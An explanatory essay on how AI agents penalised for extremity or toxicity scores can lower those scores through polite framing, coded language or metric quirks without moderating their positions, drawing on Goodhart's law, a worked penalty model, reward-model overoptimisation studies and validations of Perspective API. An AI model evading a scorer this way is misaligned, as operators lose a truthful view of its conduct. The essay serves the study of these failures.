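# How AI agents lower their extremity scores without becoming more moderate

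## What an extremity score is and how it becomes a constraint

An extremity score is a number meant to measure how extreme a text, an agent or a population of agents is. Social-media companies, political scientists and AI developers compute these scores automatically because there is too much text to grade by hand. The scores become harder to interpret when AI agents compete while being scored. An AI agent here is a language model (a program trained to produce text) set to pursue a goal such as winning votes or attention. If its operator penalises it for scoring as extreme and its score falls, the agent may be promoting a more moderate position or the same position in different words.

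In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated a campaign race. Two AI writers each wrote a one-paragraph speech from the biography of a congressional candidate, and 20 simulated voters, each a language model playing an assigned character, chose between the speeches. El and Zou rewarded only votes. An extremity score could be added to this setup as a constraint. A classifier, a program that sorts or rates texts, would score each speech for extremity, and the writer would lose reward in proportion to the score. El and Zou did not use this rule, but they mention something similar as future work, automated checks during training that would suppress bad behaviour. They add that individual checks cannot capture every form of it.

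### Four sources of the number

The campaign's classifier might measure toxicity. A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how rude, disrespectful or hateful a text is. The best-known one comes from Perspective API, a free service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. The definition does not mention policy. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) add in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a critique written ahead of the service's closure at the end of 2026, that the tool rates a short text without information about its speaker, its target or the surrounding conversation. The score, from 0 to 1, is the model's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are, so a speech that scores 0.9 is not twice as toxic as one that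 scores 0.45.

A second option is to place the speech on a left-right scale and measure its distance from some chosen centre. *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (2025) has a model label each text in a party manifesto as left-wing, neutral or right-wing, then computes

log((R + 0.5) / (L + 0.5)),

where R and L are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing labels. (The halves keep the formula defined when one count is zero.) *Comparing Architectures for Supervised Political Scaling* (2026) includes a similar baseline with the labels Right, Left and Other. A speech with six right-wing sentences and no left-wing ones scores log 13, about 2.6. It scores 2.6 if every sentence asks for a slightly lower tax rate, and it also scores 2.6 if every sentence asks for the end of taxation, because the labels record direction and leave out distance.

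Le Mens and Gallego (2023) avoid that problem in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*. They ask a model where each sentence stands on the scale and average the answers, so a more radical sentence can move the average closer to the extreme. The model can also leave a sentence unplaced if it has no relevant political content. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats the procedure on 18,263 sentences from 18 British party manifestos.

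The campaign could instead give the whole speech to a model judge, a language model prompted to rate texts for a property such as populism or bias. In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterlev and colleagues (2025) gave models the training material that human coders use, including example speeches with their grades, and asked for a populism rating from 0 to 2. On 12 speeches from Britain, Turkey and Montenegro, the strongest models came close to the human grades, though most models rated the least populist speeches too high and the most populist too low. El and Zou used a cruder judge, which was given a few stock phrases as examples and answered yes or no to whether a message used charged populist language. A writer's score was the share of its messages that got a yes. OpenAI has a grader for political bias that rates chatbot replies from 0 to 1 on five kinds of fault, which according to The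 Decoder include dismissing the user's viewpoint, covering one side of a question more favourably and refusing political questions without good reason.

Finally, the operator might score the electorate instead of the speeches. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, give every simulated user an opinion between −1 and +1 and let the users influence each other through posts. They then measure polarization, which is the variance of the opinions (the average squared distance from the mean), and extremization, which is the average absolute opinion (the distance from zero). Ten users split evenly between −1 and +1 score 1 on both measures. If all ten move to +1, extremization is still 1, but polarization drops to 0. Ten neutral users would also have a polarization of 0, so an operator who tracked only the variance could not tell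 a unanimously extreme electorate from a neutral one.

### From measurement to pressure

Some scores are used only to measure a model. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) presents a test for tracking ChatGPT's objectivity. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic's evenhandedness score measures how well a chatbot engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. A company can run such a test every month without changing the model. A score becomes a constraint when it affects which texts or models are kept, and there are two main ways to set this up.

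A penalty is an amount subtracted from an agent's reward in proportion to its extremity score. If V is the share of votes a speech wins and S is its extremity score, the campaign writer's reward is V − λS, where λ sets how much each point of extremity lowers the reward. Wehner and Fritz (2025) used the same construction in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* when they trained a small model on toxic internet comments. They set λ to 1 and added λ times a toxicity estimate to the training loss, the quantity that training drives down. The estimate came from a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal activations instead of its text.

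A selection filter is a rule that discards messages or models whose extremity score is above a threshold. Hartmann and colleagues describe developers, including Google and DeepMind, who scored text with Perspective API and removed whatever it flagged before training a model on the rest. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues simulate a softer filter, in which each recipient has a 50% chance of ignoring a post from any user whose opinion is more than 0.5 from neutral. This filter can use opinions directly because the simulation stores them as numbers, whereas a real platform has only the posts. Buyers can filter too. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 President Trump signed an order forbidding federal agencies to buy AI systems that put "ideological agendas" ahead of truth and accuracy. The order filters whole models, whatever test an agency uses to apply it.

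The simplest way to make a finished speech's score affect the next speech is fine-tuning. This means training an existing model further on a smaller set of chosen texts so that it becomes more likely to produce similar ones. In one of El and Zou's methods, the model writes several speeches for the same candidate and the simulated voters pick a favourite. The experimenters keep the majority's choice, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, discard the rest, and fine-tune the model on what they kept. Anything the winning speeches have in common, in content or phrasing, becomes more frequent.

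Reinforcement learning uses the score itself as a training signal. The model writes a text, a reward function assigns it a value, and training makes texts with high rewards more likely and texts with low rewards less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which keeps it from producing gibberish that scores well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, covers both reinforcement learning and rejection sampling, which is training on the best-rated drafts, as standard parts of preparing a language model. The reward can come directly from a classifier, as in an experiment described in *RL-IF* (2026) that uses a hate-speech classifier's raw output for "not hate". A separate classifier then scores the results to guard against reward hacking, which is gaining reward in ways the designer did not intend. Anthropic describes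 rewarding its model Claude for answers closer to a set of written traits, several of which concern political even-handedness.

In both kinds of training the feedback is coarse. El and Zou point out that an ordinary reward is one number for a whole output, even when some parts of it helped and other parts hurt. So a penalised campaign writer receives no signal about whether its position or its wording raised the score. Whichever change lowers the score at the smallest cost in votes will bring the largest gain in reward. Take three drafts of a speech, with invented figures, and let λ be 0.5:

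| Draft | Share of votes | Extremity score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical position, heated wording | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Same position, civil wording | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| More moderate position | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.325 |

The first draft has the highest reward without the penalty, but the second does once the penalty is applied. A filter that discarded everything above 0.5 would also select the second draft, since it has more votes than the other draft that remains. If the second draft, the civil version of the radical speech, had won only 0.40 of the votes, its reward would have been 0.30, and training would have favoured the moderate draft. The penalty therefore favours disguise when a radical speech can lower its score without losing many votes, which depends on the audience and the scorer.

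### Stance, tone and evasion

The table separates stance from tone, which an extremity score often combines. Stance is the position a message promotes, as its intended audience understands it. Tone is how that position is expressed, such as rudely, heatedly or politely. One candidate can propose barring a religious minority from public office in the language of an administrative memo, while another calls opponents idiots over a small change in parking fees. A toxicity classifier may well rate the second speech as worse, which would be correct if the aim were to measure rudeness.

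Jung and colleagues describe populism as a way of framing politics as a struggle between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite. This frame fits very different ideologies, so a populism score does not show which policies a speaker supports. The score also depends on tone: a speech that is clearly populist but mild can receive a 1 where a stronger one would receive a 2. A campaign writer could therefore lower a speech's rating by softening its tone, without changing the people it praises, the elite it attacks or the programme it proposes.

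A falling score can reflect real moderation, score evasion, or both. Real moderation is a fall in the extremity of the stance itself. Score evasion is a fall in the extremity score without a matching fall in the extremity of the stance, whether or not the agent intends it. If an agent gives up a small part of its political programme and its score drops from 0.8 to 0.2, the drop reflects some moderation and a good deal of evasion. Evasion isn't a problem for an operator who only wanted civil language and got it. It becomes a problem when somebody cites the lower score as evidence that the agent's politics have changed.

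Evasion takes three main forms. Coded language has a meaning that is clear to some readers but hidden from others or from an automatic scorer. Polite framing expresses a hostile or extreme stance in civil language. Exploiting one metric's formula lowers the number through a quirk in how it is calculated, as when a whole population moves to the same extreme and its variance falls to zero.

None of these requires an agent that plans to deceive anyone. If a campaign writer never learns and varies its phrasing at random, but the campaign office discards every draft that the classifier flags, the published speeches will lean towards phrasings that the classifier misses. If the next writer is then fine-tuned on those speeches, it will use those phrasings by default. El and Zou told their writers to stay faithful to the biography and didn't ask for populism, yet training on votes made populist language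 more common. The same process can work on a penalised score without anyone intending it, which is one route to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target.

Selection can produce evasion but does not necessarily do so. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) compares methods of training a model against a hate-speech classifier. The methods that curated the training data produced much less toxic outputs than the standard method when the reward guided the curation. The gap remained when the outputs were scored by three classifiers that had not supplied the reward, so it was not specific to the classifier used in training. But all of these classifiers measure toxicity or hate speech, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether the model expresses hostile positions in civil language.

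An extreme position isn't necessarily false or harmful. The abolition of slavery and votes for women were both radical demands before they became law. El and Zou concede that populism can reflect genuine public sentiment, but they still count it as a fault in a model's output because, they say, it often oversimplifies, erodes trust in institutions and divides people. A voter who believes that a corrupt elite runs the country would call the same speech accurate. Anthropic acknowledges in its account of its evenhandedness test, which Axios quotes, that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias". Extremity must also be measured from a centre, and centres differ between countries and decades. Jung and colleagues note that country experts who rate parties for populism may compare them only with their domestic competitors. If the campaign's classifier learned from ratings like that,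 the same speech could count as extreme in one country and ordinary in the next.

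## Why a penalised score separates from what it measures

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked, as a humorous aside, that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording in 1997, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

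Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, argue that Goodhart's law applies especially to machine learning, because training a model means improving a number, which makes the measure a target from the start. In one of their examples, which involves no AI, England's health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Official figures showed 90% of patients seen within four hours, but only 69% of surveyed patients said they had been. Another of their examples, closer to an extremity score, is the essay-grading software used in at least 22 American states. It rates sentence length, vocabulary and spelling, and gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words.

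Goodhart also observes that people who set targets often want to show that they have met them, and may be reluctant to intervene when they notice somebody manipulating the result. An operator who publishes a falling extremity score has the same reason not to look closely at the speeches, since doing so could only undermine the reported improvement.

### Four mechanisms

Goodhart's law does not explain why the regularity collapses. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy, the measurable quantity that stands in for it.

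Regressional Goodhart follows from ordinary error. No proxy matches its goal exactly, so selecting for the proxy also selects for error in its favour. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of a basketball team picked by height alone, which will probably play better than average, but not by as much as its height suggests. A campaign office that publishes the ten lowest-scoring speeches out of a thousand will likewise get some moderate speeches and some that the classifier scored too low by chance.

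In extremal Goodhart, selecting for a score produces unusual cases in which the score no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. A toxicity classifier trained on internet comments may have had few examples of a radical programme written in the style of a government report, because few commenters write that way. If a penalty makes that style common, the classifier has to score many texts unlike those it was trained on.

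Causal Goodhart occurs when changing a proxy doesn't change the goal, because the two are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. Demski and Garrabrant's example is carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In ordinary comments, insults and hostile positions may appear together because anger produces both. If so, deleting the insults lowers the score without changing the position.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second actor whose goals differ from the regulator's. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate one form of it with a possibly apocryphal story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so some people bred cobras. In their formula, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. A campaign writer's reward, votes minus a penalty, has the same form, and including votes is enough to make the writer's goal differ from the operator's.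 The agent then finds something that affects the metric but that the regulator had treated as fixed, which for the campaign writer could be civility.

Demski and Garrabrant say that, roughly, regressional effects appear first as optimisation increases, followed by causal, extremal and finally adversarial effects. An operator who sees only small errors under a light penalty therefore has little evidence about what a heavy penalty would do. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional effects are not what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match the original discussions. The mechanisms also overlap in an extremity score, where changing insults to polite phrasing can be a causal, extremal and adversarial effect at once.

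### A worked penalty

A small model can show how the audience and the score decide between moderation and disguise. It is illustrative, and its numbers come from no study. A speech has two features. One is the extremity of its stance, e, where 0 is the centre. The other is its level of overt markers, t, meaning insults, threats and other wording that a classifier readily flags. The audience's reward, which plays the part of votes, is

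W = 4e + 2t − e² − t² − 2ket.

This audience likes some extremity and some heated wording, but with diminishing returns. If k is zero, the best speech for it has e = 2 and t = 1. If k is positive, the two features partly substitute for each other: a listener who wants proof that the candidate is on her side can get it from a radical programme or from abuse of her opponents, and needs less of one when she has the other. The extremity score is

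S = 0.2e + 0.8t,

so it responds four times as strongly to markers as to stance, a lopsidedness that validation studies of toxicity scores give some reason to expect. The writer maximises W − λS, where λ is again the size of the penalty.

At the maximum, a small change in either feature no longer improves the result. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives the first-order conditions:

4 − 2e − 2kt = 0.2λ

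2 − 2t − 2ke = 0.8λ

The left side of each line is what the audience pays for a little more of the feature, and the right side is what the penalty charges for it. Solving the pair gives

e = [2 − k − (0.1 − 0.4k)λ] / (1 − k²)

t = [1 − 2k − (0.4 − 0.1k)λ] / (1 − k²)

for k between −1 and 1, as long as neither feature falls below zero. The table shows the solution for three values of k, each without a penalty and with one.

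| k | λ | Stance e | Markers t | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.87 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.87 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.90 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.94 | 0.02 | 0.41 |

With k = 0, a penalty of 2 cuts the score by more than half, from 1.20 to 0.52, but moves the stance only from 2 to 1.8. The markers account for 0.64 of the 0.68-point drop, and the stance accounts for 0.04. The writer could not have reached 0.52 by moderating the stance alone, because a speech with e = 0 and its markers still at 1 would score 0.80.

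With k = 0.25, the stance does not move. The penalty on extremity pushes e down, but it also removes markers. Because markers were substituting for stance, removing them makes a radical stance more valuable to the audience, which pushes e up. The two effects cancel when k equals the ratio of the score's weights, 0.2/0.8. Above that value, the second effect is larger and the penalty makes the stance more extreme, as in the last two rows.

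The perverse effect stops once the markers reach zero, because the writer can then lower its score only by moderating its stance. With k = 0.4, this happens at a λ of about 0.56. Beyond that point e declines slowly, and it returns to its unpenalised level at a λ of about 0.95. Until then, an operator could keep raising the penalty, see the score fall at every step, and still have a more radical writer than at the start.

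### What would make the penalty work

Suppose the score weighted stance heavily, so that S = 0.8e + 0.2t. With k = 0.25, a penalty of 1 would lower the stance from 1.87 to 1.47 and leave the markers at 0.53. This is the opposite of the earlier result. Weighting stance heavily is the most direct remedy, if someone can build such a score.

The penalty would also lower the stance more if the audience cared less about extremity. With k = 0 and 4e − e² replaced by e − e²/4, the audience still favours a stance of 2 but rewards each step towards it a quarter as strongly. Under the original score, a penalty of 2 then brings the stance down to 1.2 instead of 1.8. If listeners need the overt wording to understand the stance, k is negative, and removing the markers also lowers the reward for a radical stance.

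An audience that dislikes extremity produces moderation without any penalty. Without the 4e term, every step from the centre loses votes, so the writer chooses e = 0. With k still at 0.25, however, the markers rise to 1, because there is no longer a radical programme for them to substitute for. The score is then 0.80, the same as for the writer with a stance of 1.87, and a penalty of 1 cuts both writers' scores to 0.48. The operator therefore couldn't tell from its figures, before or after the penalty, whether the audience wants extremists or rejects them.

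*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models a statistician who publishes a linear formula for predicting an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. The people the formula rates then adjust their data to get a better prediction, at a cost that rises with the size of the adjustment. It follows that they manipulate a feature more when the formula gives it more weight and less when it is costly to change. If the costs are quadratic and equal, the total error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The campaign model behaves the same way when k = 0. The markers have four times the weight of the stance, so they account for sixteen times as much of the fall in the score.

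Hennessy and Goodhart also derive a correction, in which the statistician works out how much manipulation each candidate formula would provoke and chooses coefficients that still predict well after people have manipulated their data. If the loss people incur by manipulating their data depends on the absolute size of the change, shifting every prediction by a constant is enough. An operator could do something similar with the campaign writer, adding 0.64 to its score of 0.52 to allow for the markers it removed. The correction requires knowing this loss, however, which for a speechwriter means knowing how many votes each insult was worth.

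### A filter without learning

The model also gives figures for a filter applied to a writer that never learns. Suppose a campaign office produces an enormous number of random drafts, discards every draft that scores above 0.52, and gives the rest to the audience with k = 0. The favourite will have a stance of 1.8 and markers of 0.2, the same as under the penalty of 2. No surviving draft can have a higher W, because it would also have beaten this one under the penalty.

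Rejecting high-scoring drafts can separate the score from stance even without an audience. Suppose the drafts' stances and markers vary independently, each following a bell curve with the same spread. A cut-off that lowers the average score of the surviving drafts by 0.68 will lower their average marker level by 0.8 and their average stance by 0.2. If drafts with more markers tend to be slightly less radical, with a correlation of −0.25, the filter does not change the average stance.

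According to Manheim and Garrabrant, a threshold of this kind is enough for regressional and extremal Goodhart effects to occur. They mention evolutionary selection as an important variant, in which the survivors of one round determine what the next round is likely to contain. Fine-tuning a writer on speeches that passed the filter works the same way, so small shifts can accumulate over successive rounds.

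### The size of the error's tail

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, ask how bad the separation can get, starting from the equation

M = G + ξ.

The paper defines G as the true goal, M as the measure and ξ as the discrepancy between them. Because M is maximised, in the campaign it is the extremity score with its sign reversed. G is how moderate the speech really is, and ξ is the amount by which M overstates that moderation. The paper considers only the top share α of candidates ranked by M, and calculates whether M and G are still correlated among them. Its main results assume that G and ξ are independent.

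The answer depends on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly very large errors become improbable. If G and ξ both follow normal distributions, large errors are extremely rare, and the correlation among the survivors falls towards zero too slowly to matter much as selection tightens. If ξ has an exponential tail and G is bounded, stricter selection improves the goal up to a point and then has no further effect, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call weak Goodhart. If G is bounded and ξ follows a power law, huge errors are uncommon but never negligible, and an exceptionally high M almost always comes from an exceptionally large error. In this case, which they call strong Goodhart, stricter selection first improves the goal and then undoes the improvement, until the average survivor is no better than a candidate picked at random. The correlation between M and G turns negative along the way.

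How hard an operator can safely select on a measure depends heavily on whether its errors are normal or thick-tailed. Suppose the measure correlates with its goal at 0.99 before anyone selects on it. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule for normal errors, an operator could keep only the best candidate in about fifty billion and the measure would still be informative. With thick-tailed errors, they advise against keeping fewer than the top 14%. If the correlation is 0.9, that limit rises to about half of all candidates, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. A validation study that reports a high correlation between a classifier and human ratings therefore doesn't establish the most important fact, how large the classifier's worst errors are.

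A toxicity score lies between 0 and 1, but its errors can still have a long tail if the goal is unbounded. The tail then comes from the goal's own bad outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss this case but warn that their theorems no longer strictly apply. For the campaign, the size of the worst errors would then depend on how extreme the positions available to the writer are, and a better-behaved score would not shrink them.

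The error probably also depends on the goal, since a civil tone causes a small error when the speech is moderate and a large one when it is radical. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the error's tail is thickest at the worst values of the goal, optimising the measure can make the goal worse without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work through two cases where error and goal are dependent. In the benign case, the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. The measure loses its correlation with the goal, but optimising it still improves the goal. In the other case, the goal has a light tail, the error has a heavy one, and large errors go with low values of the goal. Optimisation then drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. This reverses the usual intuition about tails, so predicting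 the effect of optimisation requires knowing how error and goal are related as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation of a recommender system, again using the measure only for selection, not for learning. They drew 100,000 versions of a recommendation rule and scored each with a measure that underestimated how attached users become to what they have already been shown. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the version with the highest measured score achieved only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best version. They describe this as only suggestive, since they built the example themselves.

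One response is to optimise less hard. Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization, in which an operator takes the best-scoring fraction f of a trusted distribution of options and picks one at random. If the average error over the whole distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate for the chosen option is at most c/f. For example, with an average error of 0.02 and a choice among the best tenth, the expected overestimate is at most 0.2. This guarantee holds only while the drafts come from the trusted distribution, and they no longer do once the writer is retrained on earlier winners.

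### Overoptimisation in language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known measurements of the effect in language models. It studies reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Gao and colleagues wanted to run more tests than they could afford to have people label, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

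They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one, so that selection does all the work. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation went on. For best-of-n they fitted the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gold score, d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, and α and β are constants (this α has nothing to do with the share of candidates above). The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond that point every further step makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula with data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it held. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was d(α − β log d). Larger proxies and more training data weakened the effect without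 removing it. A penalty for drifting from the original model worked like stopping early, and gave no better gold score for the same amount of drift.

Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's categories to interpret the curves. If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would never fall. They therefore attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when the answers leave the range on which the proxy was trained.

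These results leave out the fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture it, because their models, from the GPT-3 family, were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy actively. They warned that the scaling laws might break down once models could. The curves are therefore a poor guide to a capable campaign writer that can work out what its classifier flags. The experiments also leave out any gap between the gold labels and what people want. If the gold model were a toxicity classifier, it could miss polite extremism just as the proxy does, in which case its curve would never turn down.

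### What the theory leaves open

The campaign model needs the score's weights and the value of k, and neither can be derived. A real classifier doesn't have neat weights like 0.2 and 0.8, and its response to a change in stance may vary with the topic and phrasing. The only way to measure that response is to test the classifier on texts that differ in stance but match in tone, and on texts that differ in tone but match in stance. The value of k depends on the audience. It could be positive at a party rally, where listeners take either abuse or radical promises as a sign of loyalty, and negative among voters who pay little attention and would miss a radical proposal if it came without shouting.

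Whether the penalty lowers or raises the stance depends on both. With the original weights and a k of 0.1, each unit of penalty lowers the stance by 0.06. With a k of 0.4, each unit raises it by 0.07 until the markers run out. The operator would see the score fall in either case. Majka and El-Mhamdi make the same point about Goodhart effects in general, that in real settings people observe only the measure, not the goal or the discrepancy between the two.

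## Validation studies of toxicity scores and polite extremism

The campaign model gave overt markers four times the weight of stance. Only testing can show how unevenly a real classifier weights the two, and the usual test compares its scores with the judgments of people who read the same texts. Perspective API is the best-documented case. It will close at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

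### How the score is made

Jigsaw built Perspective API by supervised learning, adjusting a model until its outputs came close to labels that people had given to example texts. According to *Incivility in Public Health Policy Discussions Spills Over to Public Engagement* (2025), the examples came from online forums such as Wikipedia's talk pages and the comment sections of the New York Times, and three to ten crowdworkers labelled each one. For a new text, the model in effect predicts how annotators of forum comments would have reacted, even if the text is a campaign speech.

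Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity requires text to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotators' instructions let either condition suffice. They also doubt the second condition, citing an experiment in which removing toxic content from social-media feeds reduced the time people spent on them. A campaign writer competing for attention may therefore gain an audience by using wording that Jigsaw defines as likely to drive people away.

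Researchers disagree about what the number means. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) reads a score of 0.7 as meaning that seven people in ten would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading. The score is uncalibrated, in that it corresponds neither to annotators' agreement nor to severity nor to how common toxicity is. The assumption that half of all texts are toxic matters a good deal. Suppose 0.7 were an exact probability for such a balanced set, which means odds of 7 to 3. On a forum where one comment in a hundred is toxic, the odds would be

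(7/3) × (1/99) ≈ 0.024,

or a probability of about 2%.

Most users turn the score into a yes-or-no label, and they choose different cut-offs. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) counts a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5. *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026) kept comments that scored at least 0.578, the top tenth of its data, and Hartmann and colleagues mention 0.7 as another ad hoc threshold. A speech that scores 0.6 would be toxic under the first two rules but not the third. Perspective API also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so a long speech is scored on its opening alone. The API's published documentation omits this limit.

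### Incivility and intolerance

Communication researchers distinguish incivility from intolerance, which is close to the distinction between tone and stance. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) defines incivility as a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone, and intolerance as content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, segregation, or stereotypes meant to disqualify a group. The paper follows the communication scholar Patricia Rossini, who argues that rudeness can occur even in productive political debate, while intolerance attacks people's rights and identities. Intolerance covers only part of what an operator might mean by extremity, since a proposal to abolish all taxation is extreme but attacks no group.

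Herrmann and colleagues relabelled 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes benchmark, whose original labels only mark whether a meme is hateful. Three annotators judged tone and content separately, and the study used the majority judgment for each label.

| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

About one intolerant meme in six was civil. A classifier that recognised incivility perfectly but ignored content would therefore flag 31 of every 37 intolerant memes (84%) and leave 50 of every 63 tolerant ones unflagged (79%). With those results in a validation study, it could fairly be called a decent detector of intolerance. If the people who made the intolerant memes then cleaned up their language without changing their message, the classifier would detect none of them, a case of causal Goodhart that the validation study would not have revealed.

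The original hatefulness labels track content better than tone, matching the intolerance labels in 89% of cases and the incivility labels in 80%. But they miss most political intolerance, which includes delegitimising opposing views and calling for the elimination of political actors. The benchmark labels 92% of the racist memes as hateful but only 35% of the politically intolerant ones. The rate for all the relabelled memes is also 35%, so knowing that a meme is politically intolerant doesn't help predict whether it is labelled hateful. The sample contained only 63 politically intolerant memes, so the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 47%, still far below the rate for racist memes.

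The benchmark's definition of hate probably explains much of this gap, because it covers characteristics such as ethnicity, religion and disability but not political allegiance. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this can be a defensible priority for a moderator, but object that the benchmark's users are not told about it. A classifier trained on these labels and applied to campaign speeches would be worst at detecting the kind of extremity that campaigns are most likely to produce.

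Separate labels help to some extent. Herrmann and colleagues trained an open model on the hatefulness labels, and it missed 75% of hateful memes. When they trained the same model on the new labels instead, it missed 52% of intolerant memes, but its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 9%. A second model's miss rate fell from 58% to 36%. Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Just Hate*, had already shown that this approach works on text. Their student annotators labelled 40,136 tweets about immigration for four kinds of incivility and two kinds of intolerance, and models trained on these labels predicted them consistently well.

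### Tests against human judgment

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. They class 18 as critiques. Another 83 test the tool, and the remaining 140 use it as an instrument: 50 to study online discourse, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. The 83 tests do not establish construct validity, which means that an instrument measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Test sets for toxicity usually take their labels from the annotation scheme behind Perspective API's own training data, so a good result shows only that the model reproduces that scheme. Other test sets measure hate speech or offensive language, which are different concepts from toxicity.

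Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), whose result Hartmann and colleagues report, compared Perspective API's scores for congressional tweets with human coding of political incivility. The highest F1 at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged texts that deserve the flag, with recall R, the share of deserving texts that receive one:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and low precision or low recall pulls it down. An F1 of 0.33 could mean that the tool found a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were right, or that it found 80% of them but only 21% of its flags were right. F1 also depends on how common incivility is. If one tweet in five were uncivil, flagging every tweet would give 0.33. Even so, the result is discouraging for using the tool as an extremity score, because incivility is a matter of tone, which a toxicity classifier ought to measure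 better than stance.

Sarcasm is one reason for such failures. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, had people rate 219 passages from three American news programmes on scales such as polite to rude and calm to agitated. The ratings correlated with Perspective API's scores at 0.51. Among passages that people rated below 6 on the 10-point scale, the scores hardly varied with the ratings. People found PBS NewsHour more civil than MSNBC's *The Rachel Maddow Show*, but Perspective API ranked them the other way round, partly because MSNBC's incivility was sarcastic and indirect. People gave one MSNBC passage about the White House 7.5, while Perspective API gave it 0.12. Jigsaw has since retrained the model, so these exact figures no longer apply.

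In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective API and those of OpenAI and Amazon. All five let through too much implicit hate speech, which conveys a discriminatory message without slurs, profanity or explicitly hateful language. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others. One example in the audit, taken from a research dataset, presents a racist claim as if it were a statistical finding. Its wording is polite although its message is hateful, a problem that is more severe with dog whistles.

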